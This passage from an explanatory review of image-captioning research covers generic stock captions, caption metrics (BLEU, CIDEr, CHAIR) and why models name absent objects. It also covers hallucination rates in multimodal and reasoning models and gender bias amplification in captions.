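A small invented example shows which captions win. Suppose the pool contains four captions from four different photographs, each eight words long, and the score is simply the average number of words that a caption shares with each of the other three. (The real system also counts sequences of up to four words.)

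| Candidate | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a man riding a wave on a surfboard | – | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4.7 |
| B: a man riding a wave in the ocean | 5 | – | 4 | 3 | 4.0 |
| C: a surfer on a surfboard riding a wave | 7 | 4 | – | 2 | 4.3 |
| D: a girl in a red wetsuit falling off | 2 | 3 | 2 | – | 2.3 |

Caption A ranks first because it has the most in common with the other captions. Caption D, which contains the most specific information, ranks last. Even if the new photograph also shows a girl in a red wetsuit falling off her board, the system will still output "a man riding a wave on a surfboard", because it doesn't use the photograph after the first step.

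Devlin and colleagues measured the results with BLEU, the proportion of a caption's one- to four-word sequences that also appear in people's captions of the same image, with a penalty for captions that are too short. The copying system scored 26.0 out of 100, and the recurrent model scored 25.7. Choosing the most typical caption was essential to this result, since copying a random caption from the single most similar photograph scored only 11.2.

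### Why generic sentences score well

Devlin and colleagues attribute the preference for generic captions to risk. Mentioning a car's colour improves a caption when the colour is right and spoils it when the colour is wrong. A system that can't be sure of the colour does better on average by leaving it out.

Correct, specific details can lower a caption's BLEU score because people choose different details to mention. Chen and colleagues found that people are very likely to write "elephant" when a picture contains one, but use a word such as "bright" much less consistently. In their simple model, each person mentions a given thing with a fixed probability. Suppose one person in five would call a scene bright. All five reference captions will then lack the word about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a correct "bright" will count against the caption just as a wrong word would. One unmatched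 word can also stop several longer sequences from matching. An eight-word caption has five sequences of four words, and a word in the middle belongs to four of them.

The effect was strong enough that human captions scored lower than machine captions. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for each test image and scored it against the other five, which gave a BLEU score of 21.7. On the same test, the copying system scored 27.9 and the best automatic system 29.1. With 40 reference captions per image instead of five, every score rose, but human captions still scored 47.1 and the best system 56.7.

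Like BLEU, the usual way of producing a caption favours generic sentences. The recurrent model used beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence. If, for example, people described one meal in ten as "a close up of a plate of food" and gave every other meal a different caption, a model that had learned these proportions perfectly would give the generic sentence a probability of 10% and each specific one much less. The search would then return the generic sentence for every meal unless the image features favoured something else strongly enough. "A close up of a plate of food" was in fact one of the recurrent model's repeated captions.

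### Unfamiliar photographs and human ratings

A system that relies on stock sentences should do best on photographs like those in the training set. Devlin and colleagues tested this by measuring how similar each test photograph was to its 50 closest training photographs, then comparing the most similar fifth with the least similar fifth.

Their comparison included two more systems. One detects words that probably belong in the caption, arranges them into many candidate sentences, and then uses a separate network to pick one that matches the image. The other, a combined system, also uses the recurrent model's scores when choosing the caption. The last column gives the proportion of captions that human judges considered at least as good as one written by a person. Five judges compared each pair of captions, for 1,000 photographs.

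| System | Copied from training | BLEU, all | BLEU, least similar fifth | BLEU, most similar fifth | At least as good as a person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model | 60.3% | 25.7 | 18.8 | 32.0 | 29.0% |
| Copying system | 100% | 26.0 | 18.4 | 33.2 | 27.6% |
| Word-detecting system | 30.0% | 25.7 | 20.9 | 29.9 | 34.0% |
| Combined system | 61.3% | 27.3 | 21.7 | 32.0 | 34.2% |

The recurrent model scored 13.2 points lower on the least familiar photographs than on the most familiar ones, almost as large a drop as the copying system's 14.8. The word-detecting system dropped only 9.0 points. Since all three did worse on unfamiliar photographs, some of the drop may be because those photographs are harder to describe.

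The judges preferred the word-detecting system to the recurrent model by five percentage points, although the two had the same BLEU score. (The judges rated the recurrent model's captions strictly better than a person's slightly more often, at 8.8% to 7.8%.) Devlin and colleagues think the judges preferred the word-detecting system mainly because it generalised better and wrote more new sentences.

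The combined system casts some doubt on this explanation. It copied as often as the recurrent model, but the judges rated it as highly as the word-detecting system. Both better-rated systems used the network that checks candidate sentences against the image, so the judges may have been responding to how well a sentence fitted the photograph, whether or not it was new.

### A stock sentence can be true

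"A man riding a wave on a surfboard" accurately describes thousands of photographs, and a model that gives them all that caption may be recognising the man, the wave and the board each time. People also sometimes repeat earlier captions, as the 4.8% figure shows, and this isn't evidence that they didn't look at the picture.

Devlin and colleagues similarly say that their copying system's captions may be "technically correct" but too generic for people to prefer them. They also fault the test, because COCO's test photographs came from the same searches as its training photographs, so a borrowed sentence often fits. A model with a high copying rate could therefore be ignoring much of the image, but confirming this requires a further test, such as removing the surfboard from the photograph.

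New sentences have the same limitation. A caption that nobody has written before can still name something that isn't there.

### Stock phrases in multimodal models

Multimodal models write longer captions, so they are less likely to repeat a whole sentence from COCO, but they have stock phrases of their own. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, had four models describe 10,000 images using three prompts per image, which ranged from asking for a simple description to asking for a list of everything visible. They then trained a text classifier to identify which model wrote each caption. It was correct 99.53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

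The most distinctive phrases included "lighting suggests" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "slightly low angle" for Gemini 1.5 Pro, "image depicts" for GPT-4o and "central focus" for Qwen3-VL. The models apparently also differ in what they tend to mention. In tests with the first three models, the classifier was still over 95% accurate after another model had paraphrased the captions, and 92.9% accurate when it received only a list of keywords from each caption. After studying 50 examples, 15 human participants picked the right model out of three 78% of the time.

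Unlike Devlin and colleagues' copying rates, this experiment does not measure how often a model gives two images the same caption or repeats its training data. A model with a recognisable style can still describe each image accurately. The first three models are also well behind the current ones. But the results mean that a large collection of captions from a single model will share that model's habits, however varied the images are.

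*CaptionSmiths* (2025) provides some evidence that older captioning systems use a narrow vocabulary. It compares systems on COCO by the number of different words they use as a share of all the words they write. The paper's own new system had a higher ratio than the older ones, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Training on captions from other models

These habits can spread because developers now often train new models on captions that other models wrote. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), this has become standard practice for image generators. Web text tends to be short and often barely describes the picture, whereas a multimodal model can write a detailed description of every image.

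*MetaCaptioner* (2025) reports that adding its machine-written captions to the training data improved a multimodal model's results on several benchmarks. These benchmarks consist mostly of questions about images, diagrams and documents, so they don't measure whether the model's own captions became more varied or more accurate.

Machine-written text does not remove reporting bias. GPT-4 wrote a significant part of the training data for LLaVA-1.5. Kamath and colleagues searched that data for number words and checked samples by hand. The words appeared in 12.4% of the texts, but only an estimated 6.0% contained a real count of something visible in the image. In COCO's human captions, the two figures were almost the same, at 10.8% and 10.4%. Many of the texts that failed the check were wrong about the number or position of objects. Kamath and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem,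 because models that count badly write the data that is supposed to teach later models to count.

*Role-SynthCLIP* (2025) describes existing machine-written captions as repetitive, shallow and confined to a narrow viewpoint, and *Efficient Multimodal Dataset Distillation via Generative Models* (2025) notes that GPT models often include the phrase "the image contains". A model trained on such text may learn to treat the phrase as a standard part of a caption, just as earlier models learned "sitting on top of".

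There is less evidence about how much harm this does. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes a system trained on machine-written captions of videos from Facebook and Instagram. Compared with captions by users, the machine-written ones made the system better at matching videos with text but worse at sorting videos into categories. The researchers suspected that repetitive phrasing caused the weaker sorting, but they found it in only about 3% of the captions, and other differences between the two sets of captions could also explain the result. They had a small language model rewrite the captions "vividly" in fewer than thirty words, which they say removed the repetition. Such rewriting varies the language without adding visual evidence, so if the original caption names a surfboard that isn't in the video, the new one may well name it too.

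Developers can also generate several captions for each image. *i1* (2026), a project to build an open image generator, found that this helped most when training images were few. But if the same model writes all the captions, they are likely to share its mistakes.

*i1* also deals with a simpler source of false captions. Image generators often train on square crops, and a caption written from the full photograph may describe objects that the crop has cut off. *i1* compared captions written from the cropped images with captions written from the full ones and found similar results, but the comparison was for image generation. A captioning model trained on mismatched pairs would receive direct examples of naming things that are not in the picture.

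## How a model comes to name an object it cannot see

Training shapes the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, and repeated scenes and stock phrases can affect a caption only through those probabilities.

### What the training loss rewards

Vinyals and colleagues trained their model by lowering a loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the words a person actually wrote. For one image and caption it is

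L = −Σₜ log P(wordₜ | earlier words, image).

This is the training formula from the first section with a minus sign in front. A word with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a word with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of captioning research, calls this cross-entropy loss the most used objective for captioning models.

The loss falls whenever the model gives the right word a higher probability, whether it does so because of the object or its surroundings. Suppose 100 training captions begin "a man on a beach holding a", of which 80 continue with "surfboard" and 20 with "kite", and that all the surfboard photographs show breaking waves and all the kite photographs show calm water. The table gives the average loss on the word after "holding a" for three models, each making the best possible use of one source of information. In the last column,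 five of the surfboard photographs show calm water instead.

| Source of the probability | Waves always match | Five exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier words only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The water | 0 | 0.13 |
| The object in the man's hands | 0 | 0 |

If there are no exceptions, a model that relies on the water does exactly as well as one that relies on the object. Exceptions give the model that relies on the object an advantage, so the loss does not reward shortcuts in themselves. But the advantage is small, at 0.13 on one word in a caption of about 11 words, and only for one kind of scene.

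Training also makes smaller corrections as the right word becomes more probable. Each correction to that word's score is proportional to 1 − P, so it is twenty times as large at a probability of 0.8 as at 0.99. Once the model can predict "surfboard" from the water with a probability of 0.99, training corrects it very little, so those photographs do little to teach it what a surfboard looks like.

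Training also differs from use in the source of the earlier words in the formula. In training, they come from a caption a person wrote, but when the model writes its own caption, they are words it has produced, which may be wrong. *From Show to Tell* calls this mismatch exposure bias. The model gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because they never appear in the text it learns to continue.

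### Prior odds and visual evidence

An idealised rule shows how the earlier words and the image could combine:

odds of naming the object = prior odds × strength of the visual evidence.

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the prior odds come from the earlier words alone. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the view is with the object than without it.

Suppose the prior odds for "surfboard" after "a man on a beach holding a" are 4 to 1, or 80%. The man's hands are partly hidden, and what is visible is twice as likely without a surfboard as with one, so the evidence is 1 to 2 against. Multiplying the two leaves odds of 2 to 1 in favour, or 67%. The model still writes "surfboard", although the image made it less likely. The same rule applies to other views and other places (all the figures are invented):

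| Photograph | Prior odds | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach, hands partly hidden | 4 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 67% |
| Beach, empty hands in plain view | 4 to 1 | 1 to 50 | 7% |
| Car park, surfboard partly hidden | 1 to 50 | 10 to 1 | 17% |
| Car park, surfboard in plain view | 1 to 50 | 500 to 1 | 91% |

Under this rule, the surroundings decide the doubtful cases and a clear view decides the rest, as the first section argued they should.

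Even a model that followed this rule perfectly would, at 67%, be wrong in one case out of three. Captions rarely include words like "perhaps", and the usual ways of generating them favour the most probable word, so the model would name a surfboard in every such photograph instead of in two-thirds of them.

Other errors come from applying the rule badly, for example by counting the same clue twice. A beach affects the model both as a word in the sentence and as sand in the image. If the sand multiplied the odds by another 3, the result in the first row would rise from 67% to 86%, even though the sand adds no new evidence.

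A captioning network gives every word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding to a word's score has much the same effect as multiplying its odds, so the rule roughly describes what the network does, though the network need not compute it literally. But the network may not keep the influence of the words separate from that of the image, and it may give either one too much or too little weight.

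A model can also make its mistake before it reaches the noun, by writing "holding". After "holding a", the caption has to name something, and if the man's hands are empty, every ordinary noun will be false. Of the two captions for the beach photograph in the first section, the one that did not mention a surfboard also did not say that the man was holding anything.

### How CHAIR counts false objects

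Rohrbach and colleagues carried out the first detailed study of these errors in 2018. The small models they tested are now history, but much of the research on multimodal models still uses their metric, CHAIR, which stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects named / all objects named

CHAIRₛ = captions that name an absent object / all captions

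The scoring is automatic:

1. A program splits the caption into words and turns plurals into singulars.
2. It uses a list of synonyms to match the words to 80 of COCO's object types, so that "player" counts as a person. It treats pairs such as "hot dog" separately, so that they do not count as dogs.
3. It lists the objects in the photograph, using both COCO's object labels and the captions people wrote.
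4. Any object that the model named but that is not on this list counts as false.

In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the image had no bench. The caption names three objects, a person, a phone and a bench, so its CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and its CHAIRₛ is 1. Another model wrote only that a woman was talking on a cell phone, which was correct. On CIDEr, a common measure of how closely a caption's wording matches human captions of the same image, the false caption scored 0.87 and the correct one 0.54.

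The program needs both COCO's object labels and people's captions because each leaves things out. COCO has a label for dining tables, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, which have no label. The captions omit many of the labelled objects. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one source, the error rates came out too high.

CHAIR counts an object as correct if an annotator mentioned it, so it does not penalize a model for repeating an annotator's guess. The paper does not estimate how often this happens.

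### Better visual features, fewer false objects

The table gives CHAIRₛ, as a percentage of captions, for six of the models that Rohrbach and colleagues tested. The last two columns come from experiments described later.

| Model | How it receives the image | Ordinary training | After CIDEr training | New object pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | one summary, repeated at every word | 17.7 | 17.7 | – |
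| FC | one summary, at the start | 15.4 | 14.4 | 21.3 |
| Att2In | attention to areas of the image | 10.8 | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| TopDown | attention to areas of the image | 8.4 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| TopDown-BB | attention to regions around likely objects | 8.3 | 10.4 | – |
| Neural Baby Talk | output of an object detector | 7.4 | – | 6.2 |

Models with attention named absent objects less often, but attention may not have been the main reason. The researchers removed parts of TopDown one at a time and retrained it after each change. The full model named an absent object in 10.8% of captions. Replacing attention with a plain average over the image raised this to 14.2%, and removing the features for separate areas of the image, which left only a single summary, raised it to 25.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from more detailed visual features, whether or not the model could shift its attention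 among them.

This fits the odds rule. A model with poor visual features has weak evidence about every object, so its prior odds determine more of the words in its captions.

### Errors that resemble a language model's guesses

To investigate the causes more directly, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two further models on COCO. An image model predicted which objects were present without using any words. A language model predicted the next word from the earlier words without using any image. They then compared the captioning models' errors with the predictions of each:

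- Image consistency is P(word | image), the probability that the image model gives to the object named.
- Language consistency is 1/R, where R is the word's rank among the language model's predictions. A word ranked first scores 1, and a word ranked tenth scores 0.1.

One model described a dish as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's top predictions for the last word were fork, spoon and bowl. A system without access to the image would therefore have made the same error.

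Among versions of TopDown with components removed, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's predictions, and those that hallucinated less made errors closer to the image model's. The FC model's errors resembled the language model's early in training and the image model's later, which suggests that it learned to produce fluent English before it learned to use the image.

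This is good evidence that language priors contribute to the problem, but it comes from a few versions of one design. It also does not rule out shortcuts in the image model, which learned from the same COCO photographs and may have predicted surfboards from sand and sea. When an error agrees with the image model, the consistency scores cannot distinguish confusion between two similar shapes from a guess based on the scene.

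Captions often named an object missing from the photograph after words associated with that object. "Sitting" and "top" often came before a false "dining table", as in "A pile of luggage sitting on top of a table". "Kitchen" often came before a false sink, and "laying" before a false bed. Real objects in the photograph could have a similar effect. False laptops tended to appear in captions for photographs of cats, and false chairs in captions for photographs of dogs.

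Furniture accounted for 20 to 50% of all false objects, depending on the model, and the dining table was the most common false object for nearly every model. Some of those tables may be scoring errors, since a real side table would count as a false dining table if it was unlabelled and no annotator mentioned it. Some false objects also didn't fit the scene, such as a bed that one caption put in a bathroom.

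### A better caption score with more false objects

Many captioning models of the time went through a second stage of training to raise their CIDEr scores. In self-critical training, a reinforcement-learning method, the model generates its own captions, and training makes those with higher CIDEr scores more probable.

As a result, TopDown's CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2. Over the same stage, the share of its captions that named an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%, and the share of named objects that were absent rose from 6.1% to 8.8%. Att2In and TopDown-BB also got worse, while LRCN did not change and FC improved by one percentage point.

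Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr does not penalise false objects enough. If most of a caption matches people's wording, one wrong noun lowers its score only slightly. Guessing an uncertain object can then raise the average score, because a correct guess adds a match and a wrong one loses only part of the score. A metric that compares wording can therefore favour naming a specific object that people often mention in that kind of scene, as well as the vague captions described in the previous section.

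Training a model with a different second objective, to write captions that another network could not tell from human ones, had the opposite effect. The model's CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3, but the share of captions that named an object not in the image also fell, from 10.7% to 8.2%.

### When familiar pairs are missing from the test

Shortcuts mostly work on COCO's usual test photographs, so Rohrbach and colleagues also used the Robust split of COCO, in which pairs of objects mentioned together in the test captions do not appear together in the training captions. For example, a model may have learned about cats and suitcases separately, but not together.

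TopDown's rate with ordinary training rose from 8.4% of captions to 11.3%, and FC's rose from 15.4% to 21.3%, as one would expect of models that rely on familiar pairs. Neural Baby Talk's rate fell from 7.4% to 6.2%, but the comparison was not fair because its object detector had trained on photographs from the Robust split.

The researchers also withheld certain objects entirely from training and then included them in the test. In this setup, TopDown named an object that was not in the image in 12.1% of captions.

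Both experiments required retraining the models on different photographs, which may explain some of the increase. But the consistency scores offer some support for the language explanation. On the new pairs, the models' errors were less consistent with the image model than before, while their consistency with the language model was similar across the models.

### What follows a false word

When a model names an object that is not in the image, that word becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest of the caption. To study this effect, Rohrbach and colleagues ran TopDown twice on the same photographs. In the second run, they blocked every word for an absent object by giving it an extremely low score. In both runs, the model chose the most probable word at each step, so the two captions were identical up to the first false object.

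After that point, the words differed 47.3% of the time. Sometimes naming one absent object led the model to name another, such as a chair after a cat or a frisbee after a dog.

Replacing a noun can change the rest of a sentence for ordinary reasons of grammar, so the 47.3% is not the rate at which one false object causes another. Many of the changed words were presumably harmless, and some changes even made the rest of the caption worse. In one case, TopDown wrongly called an animal a cat but correctly mentioned a frisbee, which the caption without the cat left out.

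### What CHAIR does not measure

CHAIR adds useful information to the older caption scores. Workers rated captions from five models for 500 images on a scale from 1 to 5. CIDEr's correlation with their ratings was 0.282 alone and 0.321 when combined with the share of captions free of false objects. The improvement is small, and the combined score still leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained.

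The metric checks only 80 types of object. It penalises a caption for mentioning a surfboard that isn't in the image, but not for mentioning a lighthouse that isn't there, because COCO has no label for lighthouses. It also does not detect wrong colours, positions or actions.

CHAIR's word matching is crude. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed "orange" from the main results of *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* because CHAIR kept counting the colour as a fruit. CHAIR can also miss a hallucinated object when the model uses a word that is not in the list of synonyms.

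CHAIR's main limitation is that it does not measure completeness. A model that wrote "a nice photograph" under every image would have a perfect score. Researchers therefore often report F1 as well, which also falls when a description omits objects that are present. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (Jeong, Choi and Yu, 2026) reports both measures for several multimodal models with seven billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named an absent object in 31.6% of its descriptions, compared with 52.6% for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. But its F1 was also lower, at 70.8 against 80.7, so part of its advantage seems to come from mentioning fewer objects.

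### Pre-training on millions of captions

By 2022, captioning models usually learned from millions of images with text (pre-training) before they trained on COCO. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, tested whether the extra data had solved the problem in several of these models. About 10% of the models' captions on COCO still named an absent object.

The researchers also tested models on NoCaps, which includes many kinds of object that COCO's training captions do not cover, and extended CHAIR to 139 broader object types to do so. The VinVL Base model had a CHAIR rate of 21.2% on unfamiliar NoCaps images, compared with 10.0% on COCO. Training it further for a high CIDEr score improved that score on the unfamiliar images from 83.1 to 87.5, but also raised the CHAIR rate to 32.1%. Before the further training, the model correctly described a green bin as having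 a face painted on it. Afterwards, it wrote that the bin had "a picture of a dog on it".

A stronger model, OFA Large, was a partial exception. CIDEr training lowered its error rate from 8.9% to 8.1% on COCO but raised it from 10.2% to 12.4% on the unfamiliar images. A larger and better-trained model may avoid the harm on photographs like those in its training data but not on others.

Dai and colleagues also changed the image encoder while keeping the same kind of text decoder. Two of their encoders were about equally large but divided the image into square patches of different sizes. On COCO, 17.9% of captions named an absent object when the patches were 32 pixels wide, compared with 14.7% when they were 16 pixels wide. On unfamiliar images, the rate fell from 46.8% to 42.3% with the smaller patches. As in the dismantled TopDown model, captions named fewer absent objects when the model had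 more visual detail.

One example combines a stock phrase with a likely pairing of objects. Given a photograph of a large black printer with a sheet of paper sticking out, a model without caption pre-training captioned the photograph "A pair of scissors sitting on top of a piece of paper."

### Co-occurrence and uncertainty in multimodal models

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, investigated why MiniGPT-4 names objects that are not in the image. They examined how often objects occur together, the model's uncertainty, and the object's position in the description.

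To measure co-occurrence, they took every false object a in a description, paired it with every other object b in the same description, and added up

|S(a) ∩ S(b)| / (|S(a)| + |S(b)|),

where S(a) is the set of descriptions that mention a. If 400 descriptions mention a fork, 600 mention a dining table and 200 mention both, the pair contributes 200 / 1,000 = 0.2. The largest possible value for a pair is 0.5, when the two objects always appear together.

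Among descriptions of 5,000 COCO images, the ones with false objects tended to have higher co-occurrence scores. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as an association between hallucination and co-occurrence. But the formula adds up values only for false objects, so a description with no false objects scores zero, and descriptions that mention more things get higher totals. Part of the difference therefore comes from how the score is calculated. A better comparison would match true and false objects in descriptions of similar length.

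The paper also presents a proof that less co-occurrence in the training data leads to fewer errors. It uses a simplified model in which the score for a second object is the sum of its own evidence and the score for the first object, and the model names the second object if the total is above zero. A first object with a score of 3 would outweigh evidence of −1 against the second. This is a neat picture of how a beach could produce a surfboard, but the proof itself appears to be mistaken. Its formula for the error rate simplifies to

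error = Φ(−a / √(a + 2κ/ρ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a is the strength of the visual signal, κ is a positive constant, and ρ is the share of training examples that contain both objects. As ρ rises, this error falls, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes. The formula also assumes that the two objects are either both present or both absent, which leaves out a beach without a surfboard.

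Zhou and colleagues measured uncertainty as −log P of the object's name, the same quantity that the training loss adds up. An object named with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.3 scores 1.20. In descriptions of 200 images, objects that were not in the image mostly had high scores, while objects that were present more often had low scores.

However, uncertainty is not a reliable warning. Jeong and colleagues found that false objects persisted even in the quarter of cases where models were most confident. The odds rule gives a reason to expect this. If the earlier words favour an object by 50 to 1 and the evidence is 2 to 1 against it, the odds are still 25 to 1 in its favour, a probability of about 96%. A model can be as confident in an error from a strong habit as in a correct observation, and a shortcut would produce errors of this kind.

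More recent evidence also points to language priors. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-3B describe 5,000 COCO images in detail and estimated how much each word depended on the image. Words for objects that were absent from the image depended on it less, on average, than words for objects that were present. This agrees with the findings from 2018, though an average does not establish the cause of any particular error.

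### Why the end of a description is less reliable

MiniGPT-4 named false objects mostly towards the end of its descriptions. Zhou and colleagues measured this by dividing a word's position by the length of the text, so that the last word scores 1. Rohrbach and colleagues had found a milder pattern in short captions, where a false object was on average the sixth word of nine.

The effect is strong enough to help detect errors. Chen and colleagues had six open multimodal models describe 5,000 COCO images, and compared several detection methods that use signals from inside the model. Their baseline used only the word's position. Given one false object and one true one at random, the baseline identified the false one about 80% of the time, compared with 81% for the best internal method on average. The baseline worked less well on newer models, such as Qwen3VL-8B, where the two figures were about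 74% and 79%.

There are at least two explanations. Zhou and colleagues think that errors and uncertainty build up as the text grows, which fits the way one false word could lead to another in the 2018 experiment. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that models begin to infer objects from those they have already named. Another explanation is that a description normally starts with the largest and clearest things in the picture and gets to small or half-hidden ones later, so the evidence for the later objects would be weaker even if the earlier text had no influence. Both may be true, and the position of the errors alone is not enough to tell them apart.

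Zhou and colleagues also built a correction system called LURE, which gives some indirect evidence. It is a second model that rewrites descriptions. They trained it on accurate descriptions that GPT-3.5 had spoiled by inserting objects likely to appear in the scene, with placeholders in place of uncertain objects and those near the end. LURE reduced the share of MiniGPT-4's descriptions with an absent object from 26.8% to 19.7%. When they left out one factor at a time, the result was 22.6% without co-occurrence, 22.3% without position and 21.2% without uncertainty. Each factor helped the correction, but knowing where errors tend to be is useful whether or not it explains why they occur. (A later section covers other remedies.)

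### Current error rates and the effect of length

The older and newer results look very different at first. *SAKED* (2026) tested five multimodal models on 500 COCO images and reports averages for the usual decoding method, which always picks the most probable next word.

| Models | Tested by | Captions with an absent object | Named objects that were absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning models, 2018 | Rohrbach and colleagues | 7.4–17.7% | 5.4–12.9% |
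| Pre-trained captioning models, 2022 | Dai and colleagues | 8.1–13.5% | 4.2–7.2% |
| Six multimodal models, 2023 | Zhou and colleagues | 26.8–71.2% | 7.3–16.5% |
| Three multimodal models, 2026 test | Jeong and colleagues | 31.6–52.6% | 9.6–15.6% |
| Average of five multimodal models, 2026 test | *SAKED* | 42.8% | 11.0% |

Multimodal models hallucinate objects at several times the rate of the 2018 models when measured per caption, but the two groups' ranges overlap when measured per object. For example, a smaller share of the objects MiniGPT-4 named were hallucinated than of those LRCN named (7.3% against 12.6%), but more of its captions contained a hallucinated object (26.8% against 17.7%).

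Length explains much of this. If 5% of named objects are false and each caption names two objects, about 10% of captions will contain an error. If 11% are false and each description names five, about 44% of descriptions will. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, which is doubtful given the chains of false objects described above, but it shows why the share of captions with an error is a poor way to compare a sentence with a paragraph.

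Even the rates per object are hard to compare, because the researchers used different photographs, instructions and length limits. Zhou and colleagues took their test images from COCO's training set, which the models may have been trained on. Chen and colleagues' results imply that 15% to 26% of the objects their six models named were false, with Gemma-4-E4B at the lower end and Qwen3VL-8B at 21%. They counted only the first mention of each object, which could raise these percentages because models probably repeat the main and most visible objects most often.

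These multimodal models are all open and fairly small, so the rates may not apply to the largest commercial systems. But false objects are still common in models that people use and study, long after the first captioning models became outdated.

### When the model reasons before it describes

Some newer multimodal models write out a chain of reasoning before giving an answer. This puts more text between the image and the final description, so the model has more of its own words to rely on.

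Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, studied this mainly in R1-Onevision-7B. They asked the model to describe images in detail and measured the rate of false objects separately in its reasoning and its answer. The correlation between the two rates was above 0.96. While writing the answer, the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image and nearly all the rest to its own reasoning.

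The researchers then divided the reasoning into steps. GPT-5 classified each step as normal or "divergent", meaning that it followed associations, and three annotators checked the classifications. A step such as "he is on a beach, so he has probably come to surf" would presumably be divergent. The divergent steps contained about five times as many hallucinations as the normal ones.

Ma and colleagues conclude that false objects originate in the reasoning and then pass into the answer. The evidence fits that account, but the correlation would also be high if some photographs were harder than others, since a hard photograph would cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer. The classification may also depend partly on the result, because an annotator who notices that a reasoning step includes something absent from the picture may be more inclined to call it an association.

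An experiment with another model, PixelReasoner-7B, makes this explanation more convincing. The researchers adjusted the model's word choice during reasoning to favour words with clearer support in the image. When they did this only in the divergent steps, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 22.0% to 15.4%. The same adjustment in the normal steps lowered it only to 21.8%. Many of the avoidable errors therefore seem to begin in the divergent steps.

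Reasoning models do not necessarily make more errors than other models. The three that Ma and colleagues tested named an absent object in 22.0 to 23.8% of their descriptions, lower than most of the multimodal results in the table. But the tests were different, and a fair comparison would need the same model to describe the same images with and without written reasoning.

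## Guessing a person's gender from the scene

A caption can rarely leave out a person, even if it leaves out the surfboard they are holding. An English caption has to use "man", "woman" or a neutral word such as "person", and the surroundings can influence the choice if the photograph doesn't make the person's gender clear. Researchers have also used gendered words to measure whether a model copies a regularity in its training data or exaggerates it. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and tested models that newer ones have since replaced.

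### Bias amplification

Bias amplification means that a model's output shows a stronger association than its training data did. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it by counting labels. For cooking, the bias towards women is

b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)],

where c is the number of images with both labels. They calculated this share once from the training labels and once from a model's predictions on new images. If the training share is above 50% and the predicted share is higher still, the model has amplified the bias.

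In the training data, 33% of the people cooking were men. In the model's predictions, only 16% were. The share of women therefore rose from about 67% to 84%, an amplification of about 17 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of 68%, which is the gap between 84% and 16%.)

This can happen even if the model recognises the gender of everyone it can see clearly. Suppose 100 cooking photographs each show one person, 67 women and 33 men in total, and in 40 of them the person is turned away or partly hidden.

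| Cooking photographs | Women | Men | Model predicts "woman" | Model predicts "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person clearly visible | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Person turned away or hidden | 27 | 13 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 80 | 20 |

The share of women rises from 67% to 80%, an amplification of 13 points. By always choosing "woman" in the 40 doubtful cases, the model gets 27 right. Guessing at random in the same proportions as the data would get about 22 right. Training a model only for accuracy therefore encourages amplification.

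Zhao and colleagues' models predicted labels rather than captions. One identified activities and who was doing them in imSitu, a dataset of everyday actions, and the other identified objects and people in COCO. On average, bias grew by 5.0 points across 212 activities and 3.6 points across 66 objects. It grew for fewer than half the activities, but some changes were large. Men's share of "serving" fell from 40% to 12%, and their share of "tuning" rose from 88% to 100%. Bias grew more where the training data was already very uneven.

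The researchers reduced average amplification by 40.5% on imSitu and 47.5% on COCO, with little change in accuracy, by adjusting predictions to keep each gender's share close to its training value. But the adjustment needs a whole collection of test images at once and assumes that the collection has the same proportions as the training set, so it doesn't suit a system that describes one photograph at a time.

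The effect is not limited to gender. Kafle and colleagues describe a model that answered "how many" questions about images and gave the most common training answers even more often than they appeared in the training data.

### Snowboards, desks and laptops

In *Women also Snowboard*, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) looked for the same problem in captions. They fine-tuned the *Show and Tell* model on COCO photographs whose captions mentioned a man or a woman but not both. About three times as many of these photographs showed men as women. On test photographs with similar proportions, the model described 34.1% of the women as men, but only 4.2% of the men as women.

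In one example, the model captioned a photograph of a woman "A man sitting at a desk with a laptop computer." A map of the image areas that most influenced the word "man" highlighted the laptop, not the person. The model also exaggerated associations between gender and particular objects. Among captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% of the human captions used a male word, compared with 81% of the model's. Among those that mentioned a person and an umbrella, 40% of the human captions used a female word, compared with 64% of the model's.

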